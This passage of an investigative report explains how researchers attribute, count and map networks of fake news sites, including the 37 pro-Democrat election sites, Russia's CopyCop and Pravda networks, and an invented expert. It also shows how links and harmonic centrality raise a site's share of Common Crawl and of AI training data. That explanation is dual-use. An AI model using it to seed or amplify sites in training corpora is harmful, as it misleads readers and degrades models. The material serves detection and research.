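The strength of a match depends on how often unrelated sites would show it too:

strength = P(match | same operator) / P(match | different operators)

Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% chance that two suspicious sites share an operator. If 30% of same-operator pairs use the same template and 5% of unrelated pairs do, a shared template is 6 times as likely for a same-operator pair, and finding one raises the probability from 1% to only about 6%. If 50% of same-operator pairs share an advertising number but only one unrelated pair in 100,000 does, a shared number is 50,000 times as likely for a same-operator pair, and finding one raises the probability from 1% to 99.8%. These rates are invented, but real ones probably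 differ by similarly large factors.

| What the sites share | How unrelated sites could share it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An IP address at a large hosting company or behind Cloudflare | They are customers of the same company | Very weak |
| A commercial template | Anyone can buy it | Very weak |
| A registration date | Many people register sites every day | Weak |
| A registration time, to within minutes | One agent registered them for several clients | Moderate for two sites, strong for dozens on one subject |
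| A certificate that lists both addresses | A hosting or protection service grouped its customers | Strong once the investigator has ruled that out |
| Private notes or AI instructions left in the code | One contractor built both, or somebody copied the code | Strong |
| An advertising or analytics account | An agency, copied code or a previous owner | Strong, and stronger if both sites use it now |

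*The Information Laundromat*, a tool that compares sites, ranks these clues slightly differently. It puts registration records and certificates in its top tier alongside unique account codes, but only when they are "valid", and warns that Cloudflare and shared hosting can produce spurious matches. The two rankings mostly agree once the investigator removes those false matches. For example, a registrant's private email address belongs in the top tier, but the name of a privacy service that thousands of owners use does not.

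Several weak matches make a strong case only if they are independent. A web-design company may give every client the same template, server and registrar, so an investigator who treats these as three pieces of evidence is counting one fact three times.

Large searches can produce many false links even when coincidences are rare. Ten thousand sites form about 50 million pairs, so a coincidence that affects one unrelated pair in 100,000 will produce about 500 false links. Grouping software often joins site A to site C because each has a link to site B, so one false link can merge two operators' entire networks. Investigators should therefore check by hand any link that is the only one connecting two large groups.

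### The 37 election sites

The Kalamazoo Beacon looks like a local news site in Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about Sean McCann, a Democratic candidate for Congress. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes it as one of 37 related sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified before the midterm elections. ChatGPT cited some of these sites when NPR asked it about the races.

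Ten of the 37 sites pose as local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. Another ten publish opinion articles supporting the same ten candidates, one site per candidate. Five more group candidates under names such as "Public Safety Democrats", and the last twelve each cover a state. Most of the sites are openly partisan.

All 37 sites went up on 15 September, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes, according to registration and certificate data from VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt, who co-founded another security firm and took no part in VisionHeight's research. In an election year, a shared day alone would be weak evidence of a common operator. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) had already described a rush of new election sites by June. Registration within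 eight minutes is much stronger evidence. If 2,000 unrelated people each registered an election site at a random moment in the same 60 days, the 10,800 eight-minute periods would average 0.2 registrations each, and 36 in one period by chance would be practically impossible.

This calculation could mislead if VisionHeight had found the sites by searching for addresses registered in those eight minutes, since any sites it found would then share that registration time. But even then, a random batch of new addresses would not include dozens of sites promoting an overlapping set of candidates in coordinated formats.

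The ten local-news sites are also linked by a description that appeared in the code of all ten until early October. It promised straight local news and, "once a content-sourcing workflow exists", stories about the community. It reads like a note from the operator's plan, pasted in by mistake. The operator later replaced it with descriptions suited to each area, so only saved copies still show it.

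NPR doesn't report this description on the other 27 sites. The evidence linking them is their registration times, overlapping candidates and some shared technical choices. Every site has a file called llms.txt, which lists its articles in plain text, and every site explicitly allows a long list of AI companies' crawlers. Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites have no llms.txt file. But some publishing tools create one automatically, so the file would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence is weakest for the one site registered outside the eight minutes, but that site went up the same day and fits the same pattern.

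The evidence justifies a firmer conclusion than NPR's statement that the indicators "suggest" a common operator, at least for the 36 sites. The main alternative is that one consultant registered and built the sites for several clients. The consultant would still be the operator, meaning the one who runs the sites, but it would be unclear who paid for them.

The technical evidence does not identify that operator. NPR couldn't find or reach anyone who runs the sites. JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates they promote, said she was not behind them and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, also denied involvement. McCann and three political committees did not respond, which proves nothing about them. The sites' support for Democrats suggests that the operator sympathizes with the party, but so do a great many people. A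 candidate can also benefit from a site without knowing about it.

An investigator also can't identify the operator from an earlier, similar case. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites with local-sounding names in battleground states and traced them to writers at a Washington media company run by prominent Democratic operatives. Axios calls this tactic increasingly common, so the resemblance barely narrows the search. According to *Columbia Journalism Review*'s checklist for reporters, *Who's Behind This Website*, technical checks produce leads but can't guarantee the name of an owner who wants to stay hidden. Naming the operator of the 37 sites would probably require a payment record, an account holder's name or a person who worked on them.

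### How investigators linked CopyCop to a person

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the Russian network CopyCop had registered 120 sites in three days in May 2024. The network registered another 35, aimed at American readers, on 29 January 2025. Most of these were behind Cloudflare, but Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that a single server almost certainly hosted them all.

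The analysts then found one of the Truefact sites on that server. The German Truefact site was on a different server, in Russia, which almost certainly also hosts personal projects of John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff. Shared servers are usually weak evidence, but they are stronger evidence here because the sites on them had other links to CopyCop. For example, two Truefact addresses at first copied sites the network had used during the 2024 French election.

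Recorded Future says that Dougan "very likely" operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute. It bases this on server evidence and on links between Dougan and the two Russian bodies that *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury had established.

The evidence is weaker for some sites. One poses as a French royalist party and has been online since August 2024. It shares hosting with CopyCop's French sites but has no stream of AI-written articles, and Recorded Future found no mention of it elsewhere online. The analysts call its link to CopyCop "likely". A careful list would put such sites in a separate column so readers can see how the total changes without them.

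CopyCop also shows how easily an investigator could count too many operators. Recorded Future found at least 43 throwaway email addresses behind groups of CopyCop's French sites. On that evidence alone, the French part of the network would look like dozens of small operators. Recorded Future also counted over 1,000 profiles of invented authors on the 120 sites from 2024, or more than eight per site.

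Even the number of sites depends on what counts as one. Recorded Future reports at least 200 new CopyCop sites in 2025, and its categories add up to 200: 35 American, 9 Truefact, 141 French, one copy of the broadcaster France Télévisions, two Canadian and 12 others. The nine Truefact sites are sections of a single web address, so counting registered addresses would give 192. The 12 others appear to include some of Dougan's private projects, which don't pose as news outlets. Adding 94 German sites that Recorded Future had reported earlier brings the total for the year to 294. Recorded Future describes this as both "at least 300" and "over 300". 300 is a fair round figure for a network that nobody has fully mapped, but the count doesn't support it as a minimum.

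Only six of the 35 American sites had carried CopyCop's own fabricated stories or attracted mentions on social media. The other 29 had so far only republished rewritten news. A study of training data should count all 35, even though a study of political influence might count only those six.

### Why published totals differ so much

NewsGuard began counting AI-written news sites in 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots often produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. That April it found 49. This method only catches operators who fail to delete a chatbot's error messages before publishing. NewsGuard's total later reached 966, according to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*.

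By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had counted 3,006 sites and was using a different method. Software from Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, flags sites that publish many machine-written articles, and analysts remove the false alarms. In June the total was 3,749 sites in 16 languages, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*.

Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, has a far larger list. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that Manach had found about 75 sites by May 2024, 1,000 by February 2025 and more than 15,000 by July 2026, all in French. Manach looks up who owns a site, then searches for other sites with the same owner or advertising number. He also checks whether a site's journalists exist and how many articles they supposedly write in a day. He doesn't use AI detectors because he thinks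 they make too many mistakes.

| Source | Total | What it counts | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2026 | 3,006 sites | Undisclosed AI-written news and information sites | AI detector, then analysts |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,749 sites | The same category, in 16 languages | Analysts' evidence of AI text and of little human oversight |
| Jordaan, on Manach, July 2026 | More than 15,000 sites | AI-generated news sites in French | Ownership records, advertising numbers and author checks |
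| Recorded Future, September 2025 | About 300 sites | CopyCop sites from 2025 | Registration batches and shared servers |
| NPR, October 2026 | 37 sites | One unknown operator's election sites | Registration times and site content |

Manach has counted four times as many such sites in French as NewsGuard has in 16 languages together, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Manach starts with one site and looks for others with the same owner, so a single discovery can add hundreds, while NewsGuard needs evidence about the articles on each site. Manach has also found only about 1,500 sites in English, a tenth of his French total, although English is much more common on the web. This is most likely because he has searched mostly in French.

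The definitions differ too, and NewsGuard alone has published two. The March announcement gives three conditions: much of a site's content comes from AI, the site doesn't say so, and an average reader would assume people wrote it. The June page adds a fourth, strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight. A site with a human editor who checks every machine-written article could meet the March definition but not the June one.

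Neither version matches the definition of a synthetic organization. NewsGuard's conditions would exclude the International Burke Institute because its articles are copied. They would include a real, named company that publishes AI articles without disclosing it, even if the company makes no other false claim about itself. NewsGuard's total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of synthetic organizations.

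The change in NewsGuard's total between two dates can differ from the number of sites operators created in that time. In March NewsGuard said the number was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Between the March announcement and the June update it rose by 743 in 103 days, or about 220 a month. NewsGuard may have removed dead sites or applied the fourth condition, or the detector may have found a backlog of older sites when it first went into use. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* notes that NewsGuard has said the true number is probably much higher than its count.

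Methods that look for new registrations also miss some sites. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company, Brown Brothers Media, that buys established publications and fills them with AI-written articles under the names of invented writers. Such a site may have an old registration date, a real history and links from respectable sources that predate the sale. An investigator with only technical records could miss it, or attribute it to the previous owner because of an old analytics code.

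### Sites and operators

Manach's list of French sites gives the clearest reason to count operators separately from sites. He told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators, mostly individuals and tiny companies, launched more than 75% of the sites. That leaves up to a quarter of the list, or about 3,750 sites, unaccounted for, though some retellings say 300 operators run all of them. If each of the remaining sites had a different operator, the total would be around 4,000, so the list alone only loosely limits the number of operators.

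The 300 operators also run very different numbers of sites. About 100 run more than 20 each, and at least one runs more than 10,000, largely to create links that raise other sites in search results. If all of those 10,000 are on Manach's list, one operator accounts for two thirds of it. A headline about 15,000 fake news sites would then mostly be about one person's business, and the total could fall by two thirds if that person stopped paying for the web addresses.

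The number of sites doesn't measure how many people read them either. Médiamétrie, a French audience-measurement company, found that the 250 AI-generated sites that Google's Discover service recommended most together had 15 to 16 million visitors in December 2025. Those 250 sites are under 2% of the sites on Manach's current list.

A count of the election sites should give three numbers: one operator, 37 sites, and ten sites that clearly meet the definition of a synthetic organization. Those ten pose as local news. Many of the other 27 openly campaign for a party. They hide who runs them, but someone would have to check whether they also claim to be independent.

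### Estimating how many sites nobody has found

Estimating how much a list has missed requires a second, overlapping list to compare it with. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two teams search for synthetic news sites in the same language during the same month, with the same definition. Team A finds 400, team B finds 300, and 60 sites are on both lists. Team A has therefore found 60 of team B's 300 sites, or 20%. If team A found the same share of all the sites that exist, its 400 are 20% of the total, which must be about 2,000:

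estimated total = (A × B) / overlap = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

The two lists contain 640 different sites (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 remain unseen. Because the lists share only 60 sites, chance alone makes the estimated total quite uncertain. A standard formula gives it a 95% interval of roughly 1,570 to 2,380.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails for real lists because the people who compile them search in similar ways. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 sites are careless and contain chatbot phrases, and the rest are clean. Both teams search for those phrases, so team A finds 38% of the careless sites and 2% of the clean ones, and team B finds 28% and 2%. The lists still have 400 and 300 entries, but the expected overlap is now about 107 (1,000 × 0.38 × 0.28, plus a fraction of one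 clean site). The formula gives a total of about 1,120 sites instead of 2,000. The teams would conclude that they had found more than half of the sites, when they had found under a third.

The 95% interval does not account for this bias, because it covers only chance. The same bias appears when researchers read each other's reports and add the sites they find there, as people who track CopyCop are likely to do. NewsGuard ties 358 sites to the network, which Recorded Future treats as identical to an operation called Storm-1516. Recorded Future's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to more than 400 sites. Even if both published complete lists, a large overlap could mean either that they had found nearly every site or that they had read the same reports.

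The estimate can also be too high. If one team watches Google Discover and the other watches Telegram, their lists may hardly overlap, which inflates the estimate. Careless matching has the same effect. If the teams miss 15 of the 60 matches because one list records a site's main address and the other records a subdomain, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,667.

Link farms violate another assumption, because finding one site often leads to hundreds more. The teams can correct for this by running the calculation on operators instead of sites. If team A's sites belong to 40 operators and team B's to 30, with 15 on both lists, the estimate is 80 operators. Even this is probably too low, since both teams are more likely to notice operators with many sites. A third list compiled in a different way would help the teams check whether some pairs of lists overlap much more than others.

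Even simple technical searches normally produce incomplete lists. When First Draft's *How to find the metadata in websites and images* compared services that find sites with the same analytics code, one service returned fewer sites than another, and a third found two sites that both had missed. Estimating the number of French sites would require the French part of NewsGuard's list, Manach's list from the same date, and a single definition applied to both. The totals of 3,749 and 15,000 aren't enough without the overlap between the lists.

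### Why random samples of web text don't answer this

Another approach is to run an AI-text detector on a random sample of web pages and estimate what share of the web is now machine-written. This avoids the bias of lists, since a page doesn't need a suspicious feature to be sampled. But it measures machine authorship, which doesn't reliably indicate whether an organization is fake, as the Burke Institute's copied articles showed.

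A sample of pages counts large sites many times. Suppose 40% of sampled pages are machine-written. One site with a million articles contributes as many pages as 10,000 sites with a hundred articles each, so the 40% could come from a handful of operators or from thousands. The figure helps estimate how much machine-written text a crawler collects, but it can't be converted into a number of organizations.

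Investigating a random sample of sites by hand could give a better estimate. Suppose researchers have a list of a country's 50,000 news sites, choose 1,000 at random, and check their owners, staff and authorship. If 30 turn out to be synthetic, the estimate is 3%, or 1,500 sites, with a 95% interval of about 1,050 to 2,100. The researchers would still need a fairly complete list, which would most likely lack new sites with few links. Checking 1,000 sites by hand is slow, but the estimate wouldn't depend on a guess about how similar two teams' methods were.

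## Mapping who endorses whom and what the endorsements gain

Once an investigator knows which sites share an operator, links between those sites no longer count as outside support. The investigator then lists the organization's endorsements and records who gave each one.

### Who gives an endorsement

An operator can most easily get endorsements from its own sites and accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the people behind the Burke Institute used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles. Another operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that most of this operation's comments replied to articles the operators had also generated. Some comments attacked *Rolling Stone Argentina* and linked to an article that seemed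 to refute the magazine. One of the operators had edited that article the day before it appeared.

An operator can also make its brand seem credible by naming it next to real ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes promotional articles that listed the operators' own outlet, Newstop Africa, alongside legitimate news organizations that had not endorsed it.

Deceived outsiders are editors, writers and researchers who believe the organization is real. Readers trust their endorsements more because these people normally check what they publish.

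Anyone can add an endorsement to an open platform such as Wikipedia, where it appears under a name that readers trust. Academic hosting sites offer the same opportunity. According to Meta, whose findings Brandt reports, Burke's operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

| Who gives it | What it tells the investigator | What to check |
|---|---|---|
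| The operator's own sites and accounts | Nothing about outside opinion, but it may reveal more of the operator's accounts | Shared technical records and posting times |
| Deceived outsiders | An editor believed the claim or failed to check it | How the article reached the editor, and whether anyone paid |
| Open platforms | Somebody with an account added it | The account's history |

Each entry on the list also needs a date and a stance, because people link to pages they attack as well as pages they rely on.

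### Pravda links on Wikipedia and X

In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Russian Wikipedia had 922, Ukrainian Wikipedia 580 and English Wikipedia 133. The most common destination was crimea-news, which DFRLab considers the network's first version. The total therefore mostly reflects links to the older portals for Russian and Ukrainian readers, and is weaker evidence about the newer "pravda" sites that prompted the debate over LLM grooming.

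Many of the links may not promote Russian views either. Ukrainian Wikipedia, for example, cited the sites heavily in articles about the war, including articles that document Russian military losses. An editor may cite one of these sites because it copied the only local report of an officer's death. DFRLab suggests that the sources were "strategically utilized", but its counts of where the links appear don't show who added them or why.

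Wikipedia's public edit history could help answer that. If a few accounts added hundreds of the links, that would suggest a campaign. If hundreds of unconnected editors added a few each, they more likely found the portals while searching for sources.

The evidence from X is even easier to misread. Community Notes are corrections that users write for other people's posts, and 153 of them linked to Pravda sites between late 2023 and early 2025. Most cited the sites to debunk a false claim or to show its Russian origin. About 25 concerned a fabricated story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood celebrities. A program that only counts links would record all 153 notes as endorsements.

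### Mainstream sites that link to Pravda

ISD found 919 sites outside the Pravda network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites to see how it presented the link. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible and did not disclose its origin. Another 11% mentioned the Russian origin but not the influence operation, and 3% explained the operation. On the remaining 5%, the link appeared only in a peripheral place such as a comment section.

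Thirty-four of the sites with uncritical links, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, had more than a million visits a month. Most of the linking sites seem to be run by outsiders who were deceived, since only about 5% of the pages belonged to sites tied to the Russian state or its influence operations.

The 81% measures how widespread uncritical linking is, but not how often any one publication does it. A magazine with one uncritical link in a year counts as much as a blog that cites Pravda daily. The category is also broad enough that it could include both a writer who links to a Pravda page for a Russian official's words, without a warning, and one who repeats an invented story.

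Pages that explained the operation averaged over 1,000 engagements each on social media, compared with about 90 for uncritical pages. ISD argues that the explanatory pages were less popular because they gained roughly 9,500 engagements in total while the uncritical pages gained more than 22,000, but there were only about nine explanatory pages and about 245 uncritical ones (81% of 303). One widely shared exposé could account for most of the difference in averages, but the figures don't show that readers ignore warnings.

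### The invented expert in African newspapers

West African editors had published articles by invented experts for years before chatbots could write them. Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* reports at least 75 articles under the name of Gregoire Cyrille Dongobada, a supposed military analyst who praised Russia's presence in Mali. ADF's *Russian Influence Campaign in Africa Uses Ghost Reporters* (2025) reports that Al Jazeera found more than 15 such writers, credited with at least 200 articles in total since 2021.

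A more recent case is "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on many articles in a campaign that OpenAI named operation "No Bell". A ChatGPT account that probably originated in Russia generated long articles about African politics for the campaign. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and worked at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in Norwegian research records. His portrait matched the profile picture of a law student in St Petersburg.

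Investigators at Code for Africa found at least nine Godsin articles republished on MSN, Microsoft's news portal, as reported in Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026). All came from the South African company Independent Media. OpenAI's report does not mention the republication on MSN. The articles were newspaper commentaries by an invented expert, not publications of a fake think tank, though fake think-tank websites helped promote his work.

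Code for Africa confirmed 42 articles, which appeared 77 times on at least 27 sites. ADF reports 38 articles and 73 appearances, citing a version of the investigation dated one day earlier. The number of independent endorsements is much smaller by either count. Independent Media's platforms account for 45 of the 77 appearances, so counting the company once leaves at most 33 endorsements. Nine of the 27 sites actively support Russia, and their editors may not have been deceived. Another site, The South African, ran its article as partner content and later promised tighter control over "paid content". Paid placement is not evidence that a publisher's editors believed the author.

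The Strategic Culture Foundation, a Russian-aligned website under US sanctions, copied a Godsin article word for word two weeks after it first appeared. Vanguard, a Nigerian outlet that had itself published Godsin, calls this the "smoking gun" for outside amplification. The copying shows that the site's operators found the article useful, but anyone can copy a public article, so it doesn't show that the same people ran the site and Godsin.

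Removing an endorsement may not remove its effects. The Sunday Independent, an Independent Media title, retracted Godsin's story about secret American aid to a South African town eight days after publishing it. But a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers also carried the story. A crawler could also have saved the article during those eight days, and the retraction would not delete that copy.

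### What a model learns about a source's reputation

In ordinary pretraining, a model receives an article's text but not a list of the sites that link to it. Endorsements can still influence the model indirectly, because other pages may describe the organization as an authority, developers may favour pages that people recommend, and a crawler may collect more pages from well-linked sites.

*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier method, MeCo, that adds each page's web address to its text during training. Models trained this way learn more efficiently, even when anonymous labels replace the addresses. The benefit therefore seems to come from labeling which texts share a source, and the result gives no sign that the source's reputation matters.

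Signs of credibility have also had little effect on models that read web pages while answering questions. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. Newer models may behave differently, and the study tested signs of credibility in the text, not whether the publisher deserved trust.

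### Endorsement as a rule for selecting training text

Developers once used endorsements directly to choose training text. OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's score for net approval. A few cooperating accounts could reach that threshold.

An enlarged version, WebText2, made up 22% of the training mixture for the next model, GPT-3, according to figures DFRLab cites. Wikipedia made up 3%, although its 3 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were only 0.6% of the 499 billion in the dataset. OpenAI thus gave Wikipedia about five times the weight of its share of the dataset. A claim that an editor copied from a Pravda site into a Wikipedia article would have received the same extra weight in such a mixture.

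For its first LLaMA model in 2023, Meta selected web pages that resembled endorsed ones. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, then discarded the pages that didn't look like Wikipedia references. A page could pass this filter even if no Wikipedia editor had cited it, as long as it had the features that cited pages tend to share.

Builders of recent open corpora mostly select pages by their text. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu estimates a page's educational value, and the DCLM filter selects text that resembles a set of good examples. Badoni and colleagues know of no earlier work that used a site's position in the network of links to select text from a finished crawl. Companies that keep their selection rules secret may use links in ways outsiders can't see. In open corpora, links mainly affect which pages are crawled in the first place.

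### How links affect what Common Crawl collects

A crawler can learn from a link that a site exists. When Common Crawl published its first web graph, a map of the links between sites, it contained 385 million host names. The crawler had visited only 65 million of them in the previous three months (Nagel, 2017, *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*). The map included the other 320 million only because other pages linked to them.

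Links also affect how many pages the crawler takes from a site. Common Crawl's engineer Sebastian Nagel explains in a forum exchange, *URL seeds?* (Allison and Nagel, 2024), that the crawl samples pages from each registered domain. The size of the sample depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, a score for how few links separate it from other sites. *Mixture of questions* (Hugo and Nagel, 2023) gives the same rule. The crawler also uses a random factor when it adds new pages to its list, according to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Nagel, 2022).

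In 2018 Common Crawl took pages from sitemaps only if the site was on one of the 60 million highest-ranking domains. This rule affects sites that publish a sitemap, as the Pravda sites do. A sitemap listing every article would not have helped a site below that cutoff.

Sampling by domain also matters for networks that host many sites on one domain. Most of Pravda's portals share a domain and therefore a rank, so a link to the Serbian portal can raise the number of pages that Common Crawl takes from the whole domain, including pages from the French portal.

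Common Crawl's Stephen Burns (2026) reports in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that search marketers also infer that higher-ranking sites appear in more crawls and therefore take up more of the training data. The first step fits the crawler's rules, but the second is less certain because developers often remove repeated copies of a page, and Common Crawl (2026) says that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that don't change. Publishing more new pages that the crawler accepts probably matters more than having it collect the same page repeatedly.

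### Harmonic centrality, with an example

The harmonic centrality of a site *v* is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), added up over every other site u

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from u to v. A site that links directly to v adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to v adds nothing.

Suppose 20 sites all link to one another and no other site links to them. Each site has 19 others at distance 1, so each scores 19. Now a news site with direct links from 10,000 other sites links to one of the 20. Assume for simplicity that nobody links to those 10,000 sites. The scores become:

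- The site that receives the link: 19 + 1 + 10,000/2 = 5,020
- Each of the other 19: 19 + 1/2 + 10,000/3 ≈ 3,353

One link therefore multiplies the first site's score by about 264 and the other 19 sites' scores by about 176, although nobody outside the group has endorsed those 19. The links within the group contribute little. An honest blog whose only incoming link comes from the same news site would score 5,001, almost the same as the first site.

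Further endorsements may add much less. If the same 10,000 sites also link to a second news site, and that site links to the same member of the group, the member gains only one point, compared with 5,001 if 10,000 different sites link to the second news site. An endorsement's value depends on how many sites it brings closer to the member, so the number of endorsements alone is a poor guide to the total gain.

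The formula above uses the distance from other sites to v, as in Boldi and Vigna's *Axioms for Centrality* (2013). The formula on Common Crawl's statistics page uses the distance from v to other sites, which would let a site raise its score by linking to them. That would fit badly with the page's claim that harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate than PageRank, Google's original link score. The reversal is probably a notation error, since the page refers readers to Boldi and Vigna.

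Closeness, an older measure, can lower a site's score when the site gains an endorsement, depending on how the calculation treats unreachable sites. A site's closeness is 1 divided by the sum of the distances to it from other sites. If the calculation leaves out unreachable sites, each of the 20 isolated sites scores 1/19. When the news site links to one of them, 10,001 new distances enter the sum and that site's score falls to 1/20,020, about a thousandth of what it was. Boldi and Vigna proposed harmonic centrality to avoid this bias.

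The size of the real web also explains why isolated link farms gain little. Burns reports 94 to 163 million domains in each monthly web graph. If 50 million sites could each reach a given site in four links, that site would score 12.5 million. Each site in a closed group of 10,000 that all linked to one another would score only 9,999.

### Finding the links that matter

The example suggests that one way to detect an endorsement network is to look for groups of sites that link heavily to one another but depend on a few outside links, and then find out how the sites got those links.

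An investigator can begin with a list of vetted sites and let trust spread outward along their links. A common version of this method is called TrustRank:

T(v) = 0.15 × s(v) + 0.85 × Σ T(u)/L(u)

The starting score s(v) is positive for vetted sites and zero for all others. The sum covers every site u that links to v, and L(u) is the number of sites u links to. Each site divides most of its trust equally among the sites it links to, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. *Page Rank in 2025* (Bertasi and Nagel, 2025) discusses running this calculation on Common Crawl's graph. It also discusses its counterpart, Anti-TrustRank, which starts from known spam sites and works backward to the sites that link to them.

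Suppose the news site in the example is vetted and passes one unit of trust along each of its links. An honest blog that it links to receives one unit. The one site it links to among the 20 ends up with about 1.24 units, and the other 19 have about 0.29 each. The group's total is about 6.7 units because its members pass trust only to one another, so part of it keeps returning to them. On final scores alone, the linked site would look slightly more trustworthy than the blog. An investigator who traces the group's trust to its source finds that all of it came through one link.

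A low share of outside links is a separate clue. The 20 sites have 380 links among themselves (20 × 19) and one from outside, so outsiders supply 0.26% of their incoming links. Network software can search a large web graph for groups with a similarly low share. The investigator can then delete each group's outside links one at a time and recalculate the scores. Deleting the news site's link returns the scores of all 20 sites to 19, so that is the link to examine.

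The investigator can open the page that contains the link to see why it is there. A reader may have posted it in a comment, an advertiser may have paid for it, or a reporter may have included it to expose the group. If a journalist treated the site as a real source, the investigator can ask how they learned of it. On Wikipedia, the investigator can look up the account that added the link and check whether it also added links to other sites in the group.

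If technical records show that one operator runs all 20 sites, the investigator can treat them as one site before calculating anything. This removes the links among them and leaves only the news site's endorsement.

### Where the method fails

A search for groups with few outside links would probably miss the Pravda network. In one year, 919 sites linked to it, and Wikipedia also has links to it, so deleting any one link would hardly change its score. The method works best on new or isolated groups that few outsiders have cited yet.

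Trust also spreads to bad sites because good sites link to them. Nagel found that TrustRank and Anti-TrustRank need very clean starting lists, which are hard to compile because large, respectable domains may contain links to spam. ISD found that the fact-checkers NewsGuard and the Atlantic Council, both obvious choices for a list of vetted sites, link to Pravda articles to expose them. The formula would count those links as endorsements unless someone removed them first.

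A link graph can't reliably separate approval from other reasons to link. Common Crawl's graph includes technical links, such as those to images, fonts and code. Wikipedia tags its outgoing links so that search engines can ignore them, and an investigator has to check whether a given graph counts tagged links.

A larger gap is that a score for a whole domain doesn't distinguish between its authors. The Godsin articles appeared on established news sites, so an invented expert's articles would get the same domain score as the work of the newspaper's own reporters. Pages on large publishing platforms have the same problem. Scores for individual hosts can separate some of a platform's users, but not two authors on the same host.

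The list of suspicious sites also goes out of date quickly because, as Nagel notes, spam sites are short-lived. Bought publications cause the opposite problem, since they keep the trust they earned under honest owners.

The most serious errors involve genuine small communities. If twenty village newspapers in a minority language linked mainly to one another and had one link from a national newspaper, their scores would be exactly the same as in the example, 5,020 for one and about 3,353 for each of the rest. Hobby clubs or researchers in a narrow specialty could produce the same pattern. More calculation on the same links can't separate the honest group from the fake one, so the investigator has to check whether each group's staff and authors exist.

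Treating weak links as proof of fabrication could also make models worse. Badoni and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text and tested them on 23 tasks. Models trained on the most central sites, ranked by a measure similar to PageRank, averaged 39.6%, slightly below the 39.8% from random selection. A second comparison used betweenness, which reflects how often a site lies on the shortest path between two others. On tasks that test factual knowledge, models trained on text from peripheral sites scored 35.4%, compared with 33.9% for central sites.

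These differences are small, and the researchers did not test harmonic centrality. But an equal mix of central and peripheral text raised the overall average to 41.4%, which suggests that poorly linked sites contain useful information that the centre of the web lacks.

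## Counting an organization's pages in web crawls

Common Crawl publishes an index of its contents, so anyone can find out in a few minutes how many of an organization's pages it has saved. Deciding what counts as a page and what to compare the total with takes much longer, and those choices can change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Searching the index

The investigator starts with every web address the operator has used, including abandoned ones. A search for a registered domain, such as example.org, also finds the pages on its subdomains, such as fr.example.org. This suits the Pravda network, which keeps most of its portals on one domain. If an organization's blog is on a shared platform, a search for the platform's domain would wrongly count everyone else's blogs too.

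Each monthly crawl has its own index, according to Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, so the investigator has to repeat the search for every month of interest. The public search page works best for individual pages. By default its software matches one exact address, according to pywb's *CDXJ Server API*, so three results for a site's home page are three copies of that page and not three articles.

Common Crawl's *URL Index* describes a better tool for totals, a table with one row for each saved page, which people can query in the database language SQL. This query counts one domain's pages in the October and November 2025 crawls:

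```
SELECT crawl,
       COUNT(*) AS captures,
       COUNT(DISTINCT url) AS addresses,
       COUNT(DISTINCT content_digest) AS versions
FROM ccindex
WHERE crawl IN ('CC-MAIN-2025-43', 'CC-MAIN-2025-47')
  AND subset = 'warc'
  AND url_host_registered_domain = 'example.org'
GROUP BY crawl
```

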